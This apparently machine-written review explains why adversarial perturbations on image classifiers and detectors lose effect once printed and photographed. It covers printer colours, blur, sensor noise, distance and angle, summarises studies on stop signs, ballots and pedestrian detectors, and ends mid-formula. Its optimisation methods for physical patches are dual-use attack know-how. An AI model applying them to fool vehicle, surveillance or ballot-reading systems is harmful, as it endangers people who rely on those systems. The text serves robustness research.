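# Why adversarial perturbations fail in the physical world: environmental noise, background variation and object segmentation

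## What an adversarial perturbation is, and what changes when a camera takes the picture

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, computed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. In computer vision the input is an image, and the change can be so slight that a person comparing the two versions sees no difference. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made such changes to photographs that the neural network AlexNet had labelled correctly. AlexNet labelled every altered picture in their published sample an ostrich.

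Random noise does far less damage than an adversarial perturbation. On handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues reduced a classifier's accuracy to zero with a perturbation whose standard deviation was only about 0.06, on a scale from 0 to 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable to people, but the classifier still labeled 51% of them correctly.

All of this happened inside a computer. If somebody prints the altered picture and photographs it, the model receives different pixel values, and the perturbation often stops working. How much of its effect remains depends on the printer, the lighting, the camera's position and the background.

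### What the attacker wants and knows

A classifier gives one label to a whole image or to a crop from it. A detector draws a box around each object it finds in a scene and labels each box. Many detectors also give each box an objectness score, which is higher when there is stronger evidence that the box contains an object of any kind.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack is harder because the model must give one particular label the attacker chose beforehand. Attacks on detectors often aim to make the object vanish from the output. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, did this to the YOLO detector by steering its whole output towards zero. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, lower the highest objectness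 score in the image.

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights. A black-box attacker has no such access and works from the model's outputs or from a substitute model. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) uses the white-box setting, partly because people who design defences need to know what a powerful attacker could do. White-box results are best read as an upper limit on what an attacker can achieve. Perturbations carry over between models, but unevenly. When Szegedy and colleagues computed them on one digit classifier and tried them on another, the second classifier's error rate ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair.

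### The digital attack as an optimisation problem

Write x for the image, as a list of n pixel values between 0 and 1, and f(x) for the label that the model returns. A targeted digital attack looks for the smallest change δ that produces the target label t:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) = t, with every value of x + δ between 0 and 1

The last condition keeps the result a valid image. The symbol ‖δ‖ stands for the size of the change, which can be measured in several ways. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the two images. Szegedy and colleagues, who stated the problem in this form, used ℓ2.

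The condition f(x + δ) = t makes the problem awkward. A label jumps from one category to another, so a failed attempt gives no hint of how close it came. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes the condition as too non-linear for existing algorithms to handle directly. The usual remedy is to replace it with a loss J, a number that falls smoothly as the model's output approaches t, and to minimise both quantities together:

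minimise λ‖δ‖ + J(f(x + δ), t)

A large weight λ keeps the change small but may leave the label unchanged, while a small λ reaches the target label with a more visible change. A white-box attacker can compute how J responds to every pixel value, and so can use ordinary gradient descent to find δ. The result may not be the smallest possible δ, because a neural network's loss has many local minima.

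A cheaper method takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, which for the true label y sets

δ = ε · sign(∇J(x, y))

The attack changes every pixel value by the same small amount ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss for the correct label. In one well-known example, an ε of 0.007, the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can store, changed the label that the GoogLeNet network gave a photograph.

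Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, turned this into an iterative method. It takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each one, and clips the result so that no pixel value differs from the original by more than ε. The perturbations are finer and, for small ε, fool the classifier more often.

Goodfellow and colleagues explained that such tiny changes matter because their effects add up across many pixel values. A linear model multiplies each pixel value by a weight and sums the products. If each of n values changes by ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, and the weights have average size m, the sum rises by εmn. For an image with 150,528 values (224 by 224 pixels in three colours), weights of size 0.01 and an ε of 0.007, the sum rises by about 10.5. If the same changes had random signs, they would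 mostly cancel, and the sum would typically move by about 0.03.

In this account, the effect depends entirely on each pixel's change being multiplied by the weight it was chosen for. If the image shifts sideways by one pixel, each change is multiplied by a neighbouring pixel's weight instead.

The linear account is disputed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the account's central assumption, that an image and its perturbed version lie in one region where the network behaves linearly. It found that they lay in different regions, and that the network was markedly less linear in the fast-gradient direction than in random directions. The sum above is a useful intuition for why exact pixel values matter, but not a settled explanation of why adversarial perturbations exist.

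### What a digital attack takes for granted

The formulas rest on three implicit assumptions. First, the attacker controls pixel values exactly, so the model receives the same numbers the attacker computes. Second, the attacker controls the whole image, because δ has an entry for every pixel, including those that show the sky and the wall. Third, the image x is fixed, and the attacker has it before the attack begins.

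Kurakin and colleagues observed in 2016 that all earlier work on neural networks had let the attacker feed data directly into the model. Some attackers can still do this: *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of risks to robots and similar systems, lists a method that intercepts camera data before the operating system processes it. An attacker with that access avoids all the difficulties described below. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) points out that such access is hard to get in practice, but it treats digital attacks as the basis for physical ones. A physical attack alters an object or its lighting, and the change reaches the model only through a camera.

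### From file to label

*Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022) divides a physical attack into four steps: craft the perturbation digitally, manufacture it, capture it with a sensor, and attack the model. Splitting the attack into smaller steps shows where each assumption fails. Suppose a researcher wants a classifier to mislabel a coffee mug.

She starts by computing δ on a photograph of the mug on her desk. At this point all three assumptions hold, and the edited file fools the classifier.

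Then she prints it. The printer cannot reproduce every colour in the file, and it reproduces the others with some error, so she no longer controls the exact pixel values. If δ changed each value by one or two levels out of 255, the printing error alone may be larger than the perturbation.

Next she places the print on the mug as a sticker. The desk and the wall are out of her reach, so whatever part of δ fell on them is lost, and with it control of the whole image. (Kurakin and colleagues avoided this loss in their own test, because they printed entire pictures, background included.)

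Lighting moves the pixel values the camera records further from the computed ones. A lamp or a window changes the sticker's brightness and tint, and a glossy surface adds a highlight that was not in the file. The values change again as the light changes during the day.

When she takes the photograph, she can no longer assume one fixed image. Lu and colleagues regard the camera's uncontrolled position as the difference between physical and digital attacks. At twice the distance, the mug covers a quarter as many pixels. Each camera pixel then averages several of the changes she computed, and neighbouring changes of opposite sign partly cancel. The sensor also adds noise, and compression may alter the image further.

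The software now crops the mug out of the photograph and resizes the crop to the dimensions the classifier accepts. Resizing blends neighbouring pixels, and a slightly inaccurate crop shifts the entire pattern. These changes can matter a good deal. When Eykholt and colleagues cropped their photographs by hand to match the images from the optimisation, one sticker pattern on a stop sign produced its target label in 100% of the stationary photographs. When they cropped partly at random, the average was 70%. Both figures come from a small classifier that they trained themselves in 2017.

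Last, the classifier returns a label, but one wrong label may not be enough to change what the system does. Eykholt and colleagues expected a vehicle to take a vote over several video frames before acting. For surveillance cameras, *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (2026) concludes that researchers should analyse the whole pipeline instead of the isolated model. A likely reason is that five of the seven stages in the mug example come between the computed file and the classifier.

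### Four obstacles

Eykholt and colleagues, who worked on road signs, sorted these difficulties into four kinds.

*Environmental conditions* are everything that varies between one photograph and the next. As a car approaches a sign, the distance and angle change continuously. Light and weather change too, and there may be dirt on the sign or the camera.

*Spatial constraints* arise because the attacker cannot edit the background behind the sign, which also changes with the viewpoint. Eykholt and colleagues therefore added a mask to the objective to confine δ to the object.

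*Physical limits on imperceptibility* conflict with the formula's λ‖δ‖ term, which favors the smallest change that fools the model. A camera's sensor will not register a change that is too small, and the limit depends on the hardware. Wei and colleagues also conclude that physical perturbations have to be much stronger than digital ones.

*Fabrication error* covers the printer: the colours it cannot make, and the inaccuracy of those it can.

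The obstacles also make one another worse. In the linear model, the effect of a perturbation is εmn. If the mug fills a tenth of the image and the attacker may alter only the mug, n falls to a tenth of its value, so ε must be ten times as large to have the same effect, which makes the change much harder to hide.

Two studies from 2026 suggest that these obstacles weaken some perturbations more than others, so a test on image files does not reliably show which attack will be strongest in the physical world. Woo and Lee optimised patches, which are visible printed patterns covering a bounded region, against a detector of vehicles in aerial images. A set of strips around the vehicle was the most effective layout in the image files, but a patch on the roof worked better once the patches were printed. They attributed this to the roof patch being more consistently visible.

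In the other, much larger study, *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026) printed and scanned 144,000 adversarial images across four models. Attacks that limited the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ size of δ were strongest on the digital files, but after printing and scanning, the strongest were those that limited its ℓ1 or ℓ2 size, depending on the model. The ranking changed even though a scanner removes most environmental variation by holding the page flat at a fixed distance under its own lamp.

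### Two ways of counting

The attack success rate is the share of inputs, correctly handled without the perturbation, on which the attack achieves its aim. Eykholt and colleagues compute it from pairs of photographs taken at the same distance and angle, one of the clean object (p) and one of the perturbed object (p′). With true label y and target t:

attack success rate = (pairs with f(p) = y and f(p′) = t) ÷ (pairs with f(p) = y)

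Suppose there are 50 pairs, and the classifier labels the clean object correctly in 40 of them. The other ten are excluded because when the classifier mislabels the clean object, we can't tell whether the perturbation caused an error. If the perturbed object receives the target label in 30 of the 40 remaining pairs, the targeted success rate is 30/40, or 75%. If it receives any wrong label in 36 of the 40, the untargeted rate is 90%.

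The destruction rate, which Kurakin and colleagues introduced, measures loss. It is the share of working digital adversarial images that the model classifies correctly again after printing and photographing. Let c(z) be 1 if the classifier labels image z correctly and 0 otherwise, let x′ be the perturbed file, and let T(x′) be the photograph of its print. Summing over all the images in the test:

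destruction rate = Σ c(x)·[1 − c(x′)]·c(T(x′)) ÷ Σ c(x)·[1 − c(x′)]

Suppose the classifier labels 90 clean files correctly but mislabels 60 of them once the perturbation is added. After those 60 perturbed files are printed and photographed, it labels 24 of them correctly. The destruction rate is 24/60, or 40%.

A low destruction rate can make an attack look more effective than it is. An attack that fools the model on 5 of 90 files and loses 1 of those 5 to the camera has a destruction rate of only 20%, though it succeeds on just 4 images. The formula also checks the clean image only as a file, so if the camera alone causes the model to misread an object, the case counts as a perturbation that survived. The paired photographs of Eykholt and colleagues rule out this error. If the print of a targeted perturbation gets a label that is neither true nor intended, the perturbation has survived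 if any wrong label counts, but failed if only the intended label does.

Studies of detectors often report neither figure. Woo and Lee report 85.51% for their best digital layout, but this is the average reduction in objectness score, not the share of vehicles the detector missed. A box's score can fall a lot and still be above the detection threshold.

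## Printing, lighting and camera noise

Even when a camera points straight at a print from half a metre away, so that distance, angle and background hardly matter, the ink, room light, lens, sensor and camera software still change the image. Some large changes do little harm to an adversarial perturbation, while some that a person would hardly notice destroy it.

### The printer's colours

When a file asks for a colour outside the printer's range, the printing software substitutes one from the edge of that range. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) measured the effect in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* by printing a chart of 216 colours, scanning it, and comparing the scanned colours with the requested ones. The median error was 14.4 on CIEDE2000, a scale of colour difference on which a person can barely see a difference of 1. Chroma (vividness)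 fell by 46% on average. These figures are for one printer and one kind of paper.

Attackers usually deal with this through the non-printability score, a penalty on colours that the printer cannot reproduce. Sharif and colleagues introduced it in 2016 for an attack on face recognition that used printed spectacle frames. Wei and colleagues write it as a sum over the pixels p of the patch, where C is the set of printable colours:

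non-printability score = Σₚ min over c in C of ‖p − c‖²

An imaginary printer has three colours, with red, green and blue values of (0.8, 0.2, 0.2), (0.9, 0.5, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.7). For a pixel with values (0.9, 0.1, 0.2), the squared distances to these colours are 0.02, 0.17 and 0.75. Only the smallest distance counts, so this pixel adds 0.02 to the score. The attacker adds the score to the loss, so gradient descent moves each pixel towards its nearest printable colour while optimising the pattern to fool the model. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores*, a 2025 study of shops without staff, uses a variant that averages absolute distances.

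The score's accuracy depends on the list C, and Shrestha and colleagues object that most studies use a generic list instead of measuring their own printer's colours. They optimised two patches with the same settings but different sets of allowed colours. One patch could use an even grid of digital colours, and the other could use only colours their printer had produced. In simulated aerial images, the patch restricted to printed colours was stronger against three of the six semantic segmentation models, which assign a class to each pixel, and weaker against two of the four detectors.

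Dullness itself seems to matter little. When Shrestha and colleagues compared palettes with equal numbers of colours, equal lightness and equal chroma, the success rate, minus that of an ordinary decal of the same size, still ranged from 3.5% to 13.6% depending on the hues. Their test with real printed decals produced no successes, but it was too small to rule out a true rate as high as 13.3%, which is above the 12.1% they had simulated.

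A printer changes fine detail as well as colour. It makes intermediate shades from patterns of tiny dots, a technique called dithering, and the dots replace any detail in δ at that scale. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, 2025), a study of attacks on classifiers that read the marks on ballot papers, lists dithering among the effects an attacker has to consider.

### Light, lens and sensor

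Glare damages a perturbation more than a change in brightness or tint does. Where glossy paper reflects the lamp into the lens, the sensor reaches its maximum value and records none of the perturbation in that spot.

The lens blurs the print by spreading each point over several neighbouring pixels. The sensor also adds considerable random noise. Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, photographed an unchanging laboratory scene every 30 seconds with three cameras. On average, 78% of the pixels differed between consecutive photographs, and the pixel that changed most shifted by about 75 levels out of 255.

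Software then turns the sensor's readings into an image. Each point on the sensor usually measures only red, green or blue, and the software estimates the two missing values from neighbouring points, a step called demosaicing. Two thirds of the colour values in such an image are therefore estimates, so the image cannot preserve a δ that changes the three colours independently at every pixel. Mahmood and colleagues describe demosaicing in ballot scanners, where a device-specific colour correction follows it.

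Rounding pixel values to 256 levels removes most changes smaller than half a level. JPEG compression removes more by splitting the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describing each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounding the strengths of the fine patterns most heavily, often to zero.

### Why smoothing does more harm than noise

The linear model that Goodfellow and colleagues used also helps to sort these effects by how much damage they do. As an illustration, not a measurement, take a score that is the weighted sum of 10,000 pixel values, with weights of size 0.01, half of them positive and half negative. If the attacker changes every value by 8/255, or about 0.031, in the direction of its weight's sign, the score rises by

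10,000 × 0.01 × 0.031 ≈ 3.1

Random noise of the same size mostly cancels, and typically shifts the score by only

√10,000 × 0.01 × 0.031 ≈ 0.03

which is a hundred times smaller. For noise to shift the score by 3.1, its standard deviation would have to be about three times the whole range from black to white. No working camera is that bad.

Brightness hardly matters either. Extra light adds the same amount to the clean image and the perturbed one, so the difference between their scores stays at 3.1. Reducing contrast to 80% reduces the difference to 80%, or 2.5. Glare over a tenth of the image removes a tenth of the difference.

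Blur can remove the whole shift of 3.1. If the weights alternate in sign from each pixel to the next, δ does too, and averaging each pixel with its neighbour gives exactly zero. If the signs are random, averaging over k pixels leaves 1/k of the shift on average, or about 1.6 for pairs and 0.35 for 3-by-3 squares. But if the weights keep the same sign over areas much wider than the blur, almost all of the shift survives. On this account, the pattern is lost mainly to camera blur and hardly at all to noise.

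This is why many attackers penalise fine detail. The usual penalty is total variation, which for a patch with pixel values p is

total variation = Σᵢⱼ √[(pᵢ,ⱼ − pᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (pᵢ,ⱼ − pᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)²]

Penalising differences between neighbouring pixels favours large flat areas, which incur the penalty only along their edges, over patterns that alternate at every pixel. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) go further and group the pixels into flat regions during the optimisation, because resizing weakens fine patterns. They displayed their patches on screens, so they left out the non-printability score as unnecessary.

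### The first photographs

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues tested how much of an adversarial perturbation survives being photographed when it wasn't designed to. They perturbed photographs to fool Inception v3, an image classifier, and printed the clean and perturbed versions on an office printer. They then photographed the sheets with a handheld phone in ordinary indoor light, pointing it roughly straight at the page. Software used codes in the corners of each sheet to find, straighten and crop the pictures. Each test used 102 images.

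They compared the one-step fast gradient sign method, their own basic iterative method, and a least-likely-class attack, which takes its small steps towards the label that the classifier considers least probable. These are the destruction rates for randomly chosen images, with ε in levels out of 255:

| ε | One-step | Basic iterative | Least-likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12.5% | 40.4% | 72.2% |
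| 8 | 33.3% | 52.1% | 86.3% |
| 4 | 46.7% | 52.4% | 90.3% |
| 2 | 61.1% | 71.7% | 82.1% |

Larger perturbations mostly survived printing and photographing better than smaller ones, and the one-step attack survived best at every size. Attacks that were more effective on the digital files survived less well. At an ε of 16, the classifier still labelled 36% of the one-step files correctly, but only 1% of the least-likely-class files. After printing and photographing, the least-likely-class attack at an ε of 4 had almost no effect. The classifier correctly labelled 76.8% of the photographed clean prints and 75.8% of the perturbed ones.

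Kurakin and colleagues explain this by the subtlety of the iterative perturbations, which depend on exact combinations of pixel values. A further test supports their explanation. They selected images on which the attack had produced a wrong label with a confidence of at least 0.8, as a careful attacker might. With ε at 16, the destruction rate fell from 12.5% to 5.1% for the one-step attack but rose from 40.4% to 60.0% for the basic iterative attack. An iterative attack seems to gain its last bit of confidence from fine adjustments that the camera then removes. Each rate is based on a few dozen to about a hundred images, so small differences in the table mean little, but the gap between the methods is too wide and too regular to be chance.

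### Where real networks depart from the linear picture

Kurakin and colleagues also applied one change at a time to 1,000 image files, with ε at 16, to see which part of the process destroyed the perturbations. Changes in brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5% of the one-step and basic iterative perturbations and fewer than 20% of the least-likely-class ones, much as the linear example suggests. Blur, JPEG compression and random noise undid far more, with destruction rates reaching 80% to 90% for the iterative attacks. The noise result differs from the linear example, where random noise has almost no effect on the perturbation.

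Graese, Rozsa and Boult (2016), in *Assessing Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks*, found a weaker version of the same effect. They printed and scanned an image, estimated that this had blurred it by about one pixel across and half a pixel down, and simulated such changes on 10,000 perturbed images of handwritten digits. Blur restored the correct label for 59% of the one-step perturbations, and a small amount of noise did so for 28%. For a variant of the attack that makes smaller changes, the figures were 65% and 58%. Moving the image sideways by one pixel restored the correct label about two thirds of the time for both attacks.

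Part of the explanation is how these perturbations came about. The procedure raised ε only until the label changed and then stopped, so every image lay just across the border between two labels. In the linear example, a perturbation that clears the threshold by 0.01 can fail because of a random shift of 0.03, although noise would never undo the full 3.1. The other part is that a deep network is not one weighted sum. Its response to each pixel depends on the values of the others, and an iterative attack adjusts its pattern to one particular state of the network, which noise disturbs. (Some defences exploit this by adding noise or compressing images on purpose.)

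Graese and colleagues found that turning every pixel fully black or fully white, as software for reading documents often does, restored the correct label for 99% of the perturbed digits. They called adversarial examples for text an academic curiosity, which was too strong even for paper documents, because they had tested only perturbations that weren't designed to survive this processing. The method also suits digits better than photographs. Digits are already nearly black and white, so the rounding loses nothing, but a photograph of a street would lose most of its content.

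### Learning what the printer and camera do

The non-printability score helps an attacker avoid colours a printer can't reproduce, but it doesn't predict how printable colours will look in a photograph, which a model trained on real prints can do. For *Connecting the Digital and Physical World* (2019), Jan, Messou and colleagues printed 200 images, photographed the prints, and trained a neural network to imitate each photograph from the original file. A second network learned to tell the imitations from real photographs, which pushed the first to produce better imitations.

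To attack a new image, they used the trained network to turn it into an imitation photograph, added a perturbation computed on that imitation, and printed the result. They had noticed that printing and photographing an image degrades it most the first time. On a similarity scale where identical images score 1, the score fell to 0.69 after one round, 0.54 after two and 0.49 after three. An image that already looks like a photograph should therefore degrade less when it is printed and photographed.

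The attacks targeted the least likely labels, and all of them succeeded on 100% of the 102 digital image files. In photographs taken from the front, a plain iterative attack succeeded 0% of the time, and more than doubling the size of its perturbation raised the rate to only 1%. Expectation over transformation (EOT) reached 78%. It optimises one perturbation for its average effect over many randomly sampled viewing conditions. Combining EOT with the learned model raised the rate to 91%. The perturbations also worked with equipment the model had not been trained on, succeeding 90% of the time with another phone and 97% with a higher-resolution laser printer. On different classifiers, success rates fell to between 35% and 54%.

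It is unclear whether the accuracy of the printer imitation explains the improvement from 78% to 91%. When Jan and colleagues replaced the imitation with a real photograph of the print, the rate was 84%. A second version of their network produced more faithful imitations but reached only 85%. They suspect that the imitations lose some features of the original object, which makes them easier to push towards another label. If so, part of the improvement comes from starting with a degraded picture. EOT, which does not model printers, had already produced most of the increase from 0%.

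More recent attacks use simpler models of the same process. *TRAP* (2026), an attack on models that control robots, photographs a printed board of colours and trains a small network on the differences between the original and photographed colours, so the network learns only the colour change. *CAAP* (2026), an attack on palmprint recognition, simulates the degradation with random changes to the whole photographed region instead of the patch alone, which is more realistic because a real camera also degrades the skin around the patch.

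### Recent measurements of the loss

Better printers have not removed the problem. Biton and colleagues made patches for five objects, including a car, a stop sign, a cup and a potted plant, and printed them on an industrial printer that costs about $35,000. With the camera half a metre away, two detectors gave the clean objects an average confidence of 0.97. Patches pasted into the image files lowered it to 0.66, but printed patches lowered it only to 0.90, less than a quarter of the digital drop. For the potted plant, both detectors' confidence was slightly higher with the printed patch than without it.

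The detectors, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, date from the 2010s, so the absolute values are a poor guide to current systems. The comparison between file and print is still informative because the model, patch and camera stayed the same. Biton and colleagues attribute the loss to the printed colours and changing sensor values. They report that 99% of a patch's pixels differed between file and print, but that count includes changes of a single level, which would hardly matter. They did not test the two causes separately, so their experiment gives better evidence of the size of the loss than of its causes.

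Projecting the patch onto the object avoids printing, and optimising it through the camera means that every trial includes the real light and the real sensor. This method hid a cup that the printed patch had failed to hide. It needs a projector in view of the object and a suitable surface, preferably light-coloured. The projected patterns also altered the image more than the printed ones did.

How much effectiveness an attack can lose and still be useful depends on the target. Mahmood and colleagues found that ordinary printing and scanning drastically weakened their perturbations of ballot papers, as Graese and colleagues would have predicted. Some of the attacks still worked on some of the classifiers. The researchers had trained these classifiers themselves, and no voting machine is known to use them. Mahmood and colleagues point out that an attack that succeeds on 5% of ballots can change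 the winner of a close race.

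## Distance and viewing angle

Printing and lighting change only a perturbation's colours, but moving the camera also changes its layout. The perturbation then covers a different number of pixels in a different shape, so the model receives a pattern that the attacker did not compute.

### How many pixels the pattern gets

In the simplest description of a camera, the pinhole model, light from each point of the scene travels in a straight line through one small opening. For an object that faces the camera,

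width in pixels = focal length in pixels × object width ÷ distance

A camera's focal length in pixels depends on its lens and the sensor's resolution. If the focal length is 1,000 pixels, a road sign 0.75 m wide spans 150 pixels at 5 m and about 19 at 40 m.

Suppose the perturbation on that sign is a checkerboard 30 squares across, with each square 2.5 cm wide. At 5 m each square is 5 pixels wide and the camera records the board clearly. At 25 m each square is one pixel wide. If the squares line up with the pixels, the camera still records black and white, but if they sit half a pixel to one side, every pixel averages equal parts of both and the board appears plain grey. Beyond 25 m each square is less than one pixel wide, and the camera can no longer resolve the board however it is aligned.

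The sensor may also record a pattern that is not on the sign, an effect called aliasing. At 40 m, with 30 squares across 19 pixels, it can produce a faint checkerboard whose squares seem to be 10 cm wide. Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) note in *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World* that cameras commonly have a blurring filter in front of the sensor to prevent aliasing, which removes still more of the fine detail.

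The model's software then resizes the image. If it shrinks a frame from 1,920 pixels across to 640, the effective focal length falls to a third, and the limit for the checkerboard drops from 25 m to about 8 m. For a classifier that takes crops 128 pixels wide, the software enlarges the sign at 40 m almost sevenfold. Enlarging only interpolates between the pixels the camera recorded, so it doesn't restore the squares.

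Viewing angle matters less than distance at first. When the camera views the sign from an angle θ to the side at the same distance, the sign's width in the image is multiplied by cos θ, while its height stays about the same. This foreshortening reduces the width by 3% at 15°, 13% at 30° and 50% at 60°, where the checkerboard's limit falls to 12.5 m. Perspective also skews the pattern at close range. At 5 m and 60°, the sign's near edge appears about 14% taller than its far edge.

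A mismatch of scale may explain why printed patches failed in the drone tests reported in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022). The researchers computed patches that worked well on overhead image files, printed them at up to 1.2 m square, and filmed them from a drone in a desert, some on the ground and some on a Jeep. They found no frame in which a patch worked. The prints did cause false detections in close-up phone photographs, and a patch pasted into an image of the same desert also worked, so neither the printing nor the location alone explains the failure. In one set of the original image files, each pixel covered 0.3 m of ground, so a 160-pixel patch was equivalent to a square 48 m wide, about 40 times the width of the largest print. The researchers suspected that this mismatch was the main cause, but found it hard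 to test directly.

### The stop-sign experiment of 2017

To test the effect of distance, Lu and colleagues photographed stop signs from a car, cropped out the signs, and perturbed 100 of the crops to fool the YOLO detector. There was no established way to attack a detector, so to check that the results weren't specific to their method, they also perturbed 30 crops to fool a traffic-sign classifier they had trained.

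Lu and colleagues used three attacks: the one-step fast gradient sign method, its iterative version, and the L-BFGS attack that Szegedy and colleagues had used, named after its optimisation algorithm. They made the perturbations large to give the attacks every advantage, and they mention that smaller ones were even less effective. The one-step attack changed pixel values by 51 levels out of 255, over three times the largest change that Kurakin and colleagues had printed.

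The clean and perturbed signs were printed on A4 paper and photographed with a webcam from 0.5 m and 1.5 m. By the pinhole relation, a sign as wide as the page (21 cm) looks as large at 1.5 m as a 0.75 m sign does at 5.4 m, so even the photographs taken from farther away correspond to a sign quite close to a car. The YOLO detector scored all the photographs, including those of signs perturbed to fool the classifier.

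| Model attacked | Perturbation | Detected at 0.5 m | Detected at 1.5 m | Destruction rate at 0.5 m | Destruction rate at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | None | 65% | 28% | – | – |
| Detector | One-step | 57% | 29% | 78% | 82% |
| Detector | Iterative | 29% | 27% | 32% | 86% |
| Detector | L-BFGS | 34% | 33% | 51% | 93% |
| Classifier | None | 67% | 30% | – | – |
| Classifier | One-step | 47% | 7% | 70% | 22% |
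| Classifier | Iterative | 40% | 20% | 60% | 67% |
| Classifier | L-BFGS | 67% | 34% | 90% | 100% |

The iterative attack on the detector supports their thesis best. At 0.5 m, the detector found 65% of the clean signs and 29% of the perturbed ones. At 1.5 m, it found 28% of the clean signs and 27% of the perturbed ones, so the perturbation made almost no difference.

The one-step attack on the classifier, by contrast, worked much better from farther away. Lu and colleagues think the perturbations computed for the classifier were coarser and so easier to see from a distance. They conclude that each perturbation works best at some distance and weakens at shorter or longer ones. This agrees with the checkerboard arithmetic, but the 22% figure is based on very few prints. The published rates match a calculation that divides by the number of clean prints the detector found at the same distance,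 whereas the usual definition divides by the number of clean files. For the classifier's signs at 1.5 m, the detector found nine clean prints, so 22% is two out of nine.

The detector missed 72% of the clean signs at 1.5 m, which weakens the other results at that distance too. The 28% it found were probably the clearest and may also be the hardest to hide, so this selection could explain part of the rise from 32% to 86%. Following the same signs at both distances would show whether it does, but the published totals don't separate them.

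A later experiment avoids this weakness. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, printed traffic signs on A4 paper with perturbations along their edges, and photographed them with a phone from 0.5 m, 1 m and 1.5 m, straight on and from 15° to either side. All four classifiers labelled every clean sign correctly. The perturbations succeeded 78.3% of the time against the classifier used to compute them. Success fell with distance but hardly changed with angle. This is only weak evidence that the perturbations tolerate angled views, since a sign seen from 15° looks only 3% narrower.

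The fall with distance is harder to explain. If a sign filled the page, a phone with an ordinary lens 1.5 m away would still record it a few hundred pixels wide, more than the 128 pixels the classifier receives. Ji and colleagues attribute the fall to poorer sampling at a distance, but focus, blur or the phone's image processing may matter more here than the number of pixels.

### Would a moving car misread the sign?

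Lu and colleagues inferred that a car would misread a perturbed sign only over a small range of distances, so a majority vote over recent frames would give the correct reading. They also expected the car to read most of the early frames correctly, because it first sees the sign from far away, where perturbations are weakest.

Geometry partly supports the small range. Suppose a perturbation works best when the sign is 50 pixels wide, which is its width at 15 m for the sign and camera above, and still works if that width changes by up to 10%. It then works from about 13.6 m to 16.7 m, and a car at 50 km/h crosses that stretch in less than a quarter of a second. But the range grows in proportion to the distance at which the perturbation works best, so with the same tolerance, one that works best at 40 m would work over about 8 m of road.

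They also ran a road test, attaching poster prints to a real stop sign and driving towards it several times with a webcam fixed to the car's windscreen. The detector ran on two frames per second and rarely misread the perturbed signs. In one run it mistook a sign for a sports ball in two frames, which they attributed to low resolution and ordinary error. But at two frames per second, a car at 50 km/h travels 7 m between frames, so it could drive through a 3 m range without recording an image there.

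Lu and colleagues have even less evidence on viewing angle. In the laboratory, the detector recognised a perturbed sign at distances from 20 cm to 2 m, except from one angle at about 20 cm, where it consistently misidentified the sign as a toilet. They called this a simple experiment and wanted a fuller one.

So the inference held for the perturbations they tested, but they had computed each one for a single view, and the objective did not reward success at any other size or angle. They also admitted that their attack on the detector was inefficient because it targeted the entire output, including box coordinates that have little to do with whether the detector recognises the sign.

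The paper's title sounds final, but Lu and colleagues leave open whether anyone can construct perturbations that work under many or most viewing conditions. They say that adversarial examples may prove a mere curiosity if nobody can. Within months, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) gave part of the answer in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, reporting physical objects that fooled two detectors, though only with large perturbations.

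A test should measure how long errors continue without a break, because a long run of errors would defeat a vote and an average over all distances can hide it. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) therefore reports the longest continuous period in which a detector misses a pedestrian, in video recorded from 20 m away down to 0 m.

### Patterns that work near and patterns that work far

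Making an adversarial pattern coarse isn't enough to make it work at all distances. Up close, the camera records both coarse shapes and fine texture, and both affect the model. From far away, it records only the coarse shapes. If the coarse shapes that fool the model at 30 m differ from those that fool it at 5 m, improving the pattern for one distance makes it worse for the other.

To make a detector report an object that wasn't there, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing isn’t Believing*, computed one pattern for long distances and another for short ones, then nested them in a single print. They report that their attacks succeeded up to 92.4% of the time, at distances from 1 to 25 m and angles of up to 60° to either side. The 92.4% figure is a best case across several techniques, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of nesting.

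Cheng and colleagues tested for a conflict between short-range and long-range performance by optimising two patches to hide pedestrians over the full range of distances, with the same settings but different random starting patterns. In simulation, one patch worked better at short range and the other at long range, and their average success rates were 56% and 43%. Without a conflict, the results should depend less on the starting pattern.

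Their remedy gives the coarse shapes to the far distances and the fine texture to the near ones. The optimisation first concentrates on distant images. It then concentrates on close ones, with a penalty for altering the coarse shapes it has already found:

loss = J + Σ σ · ‖B(P₁) − B(P)‖

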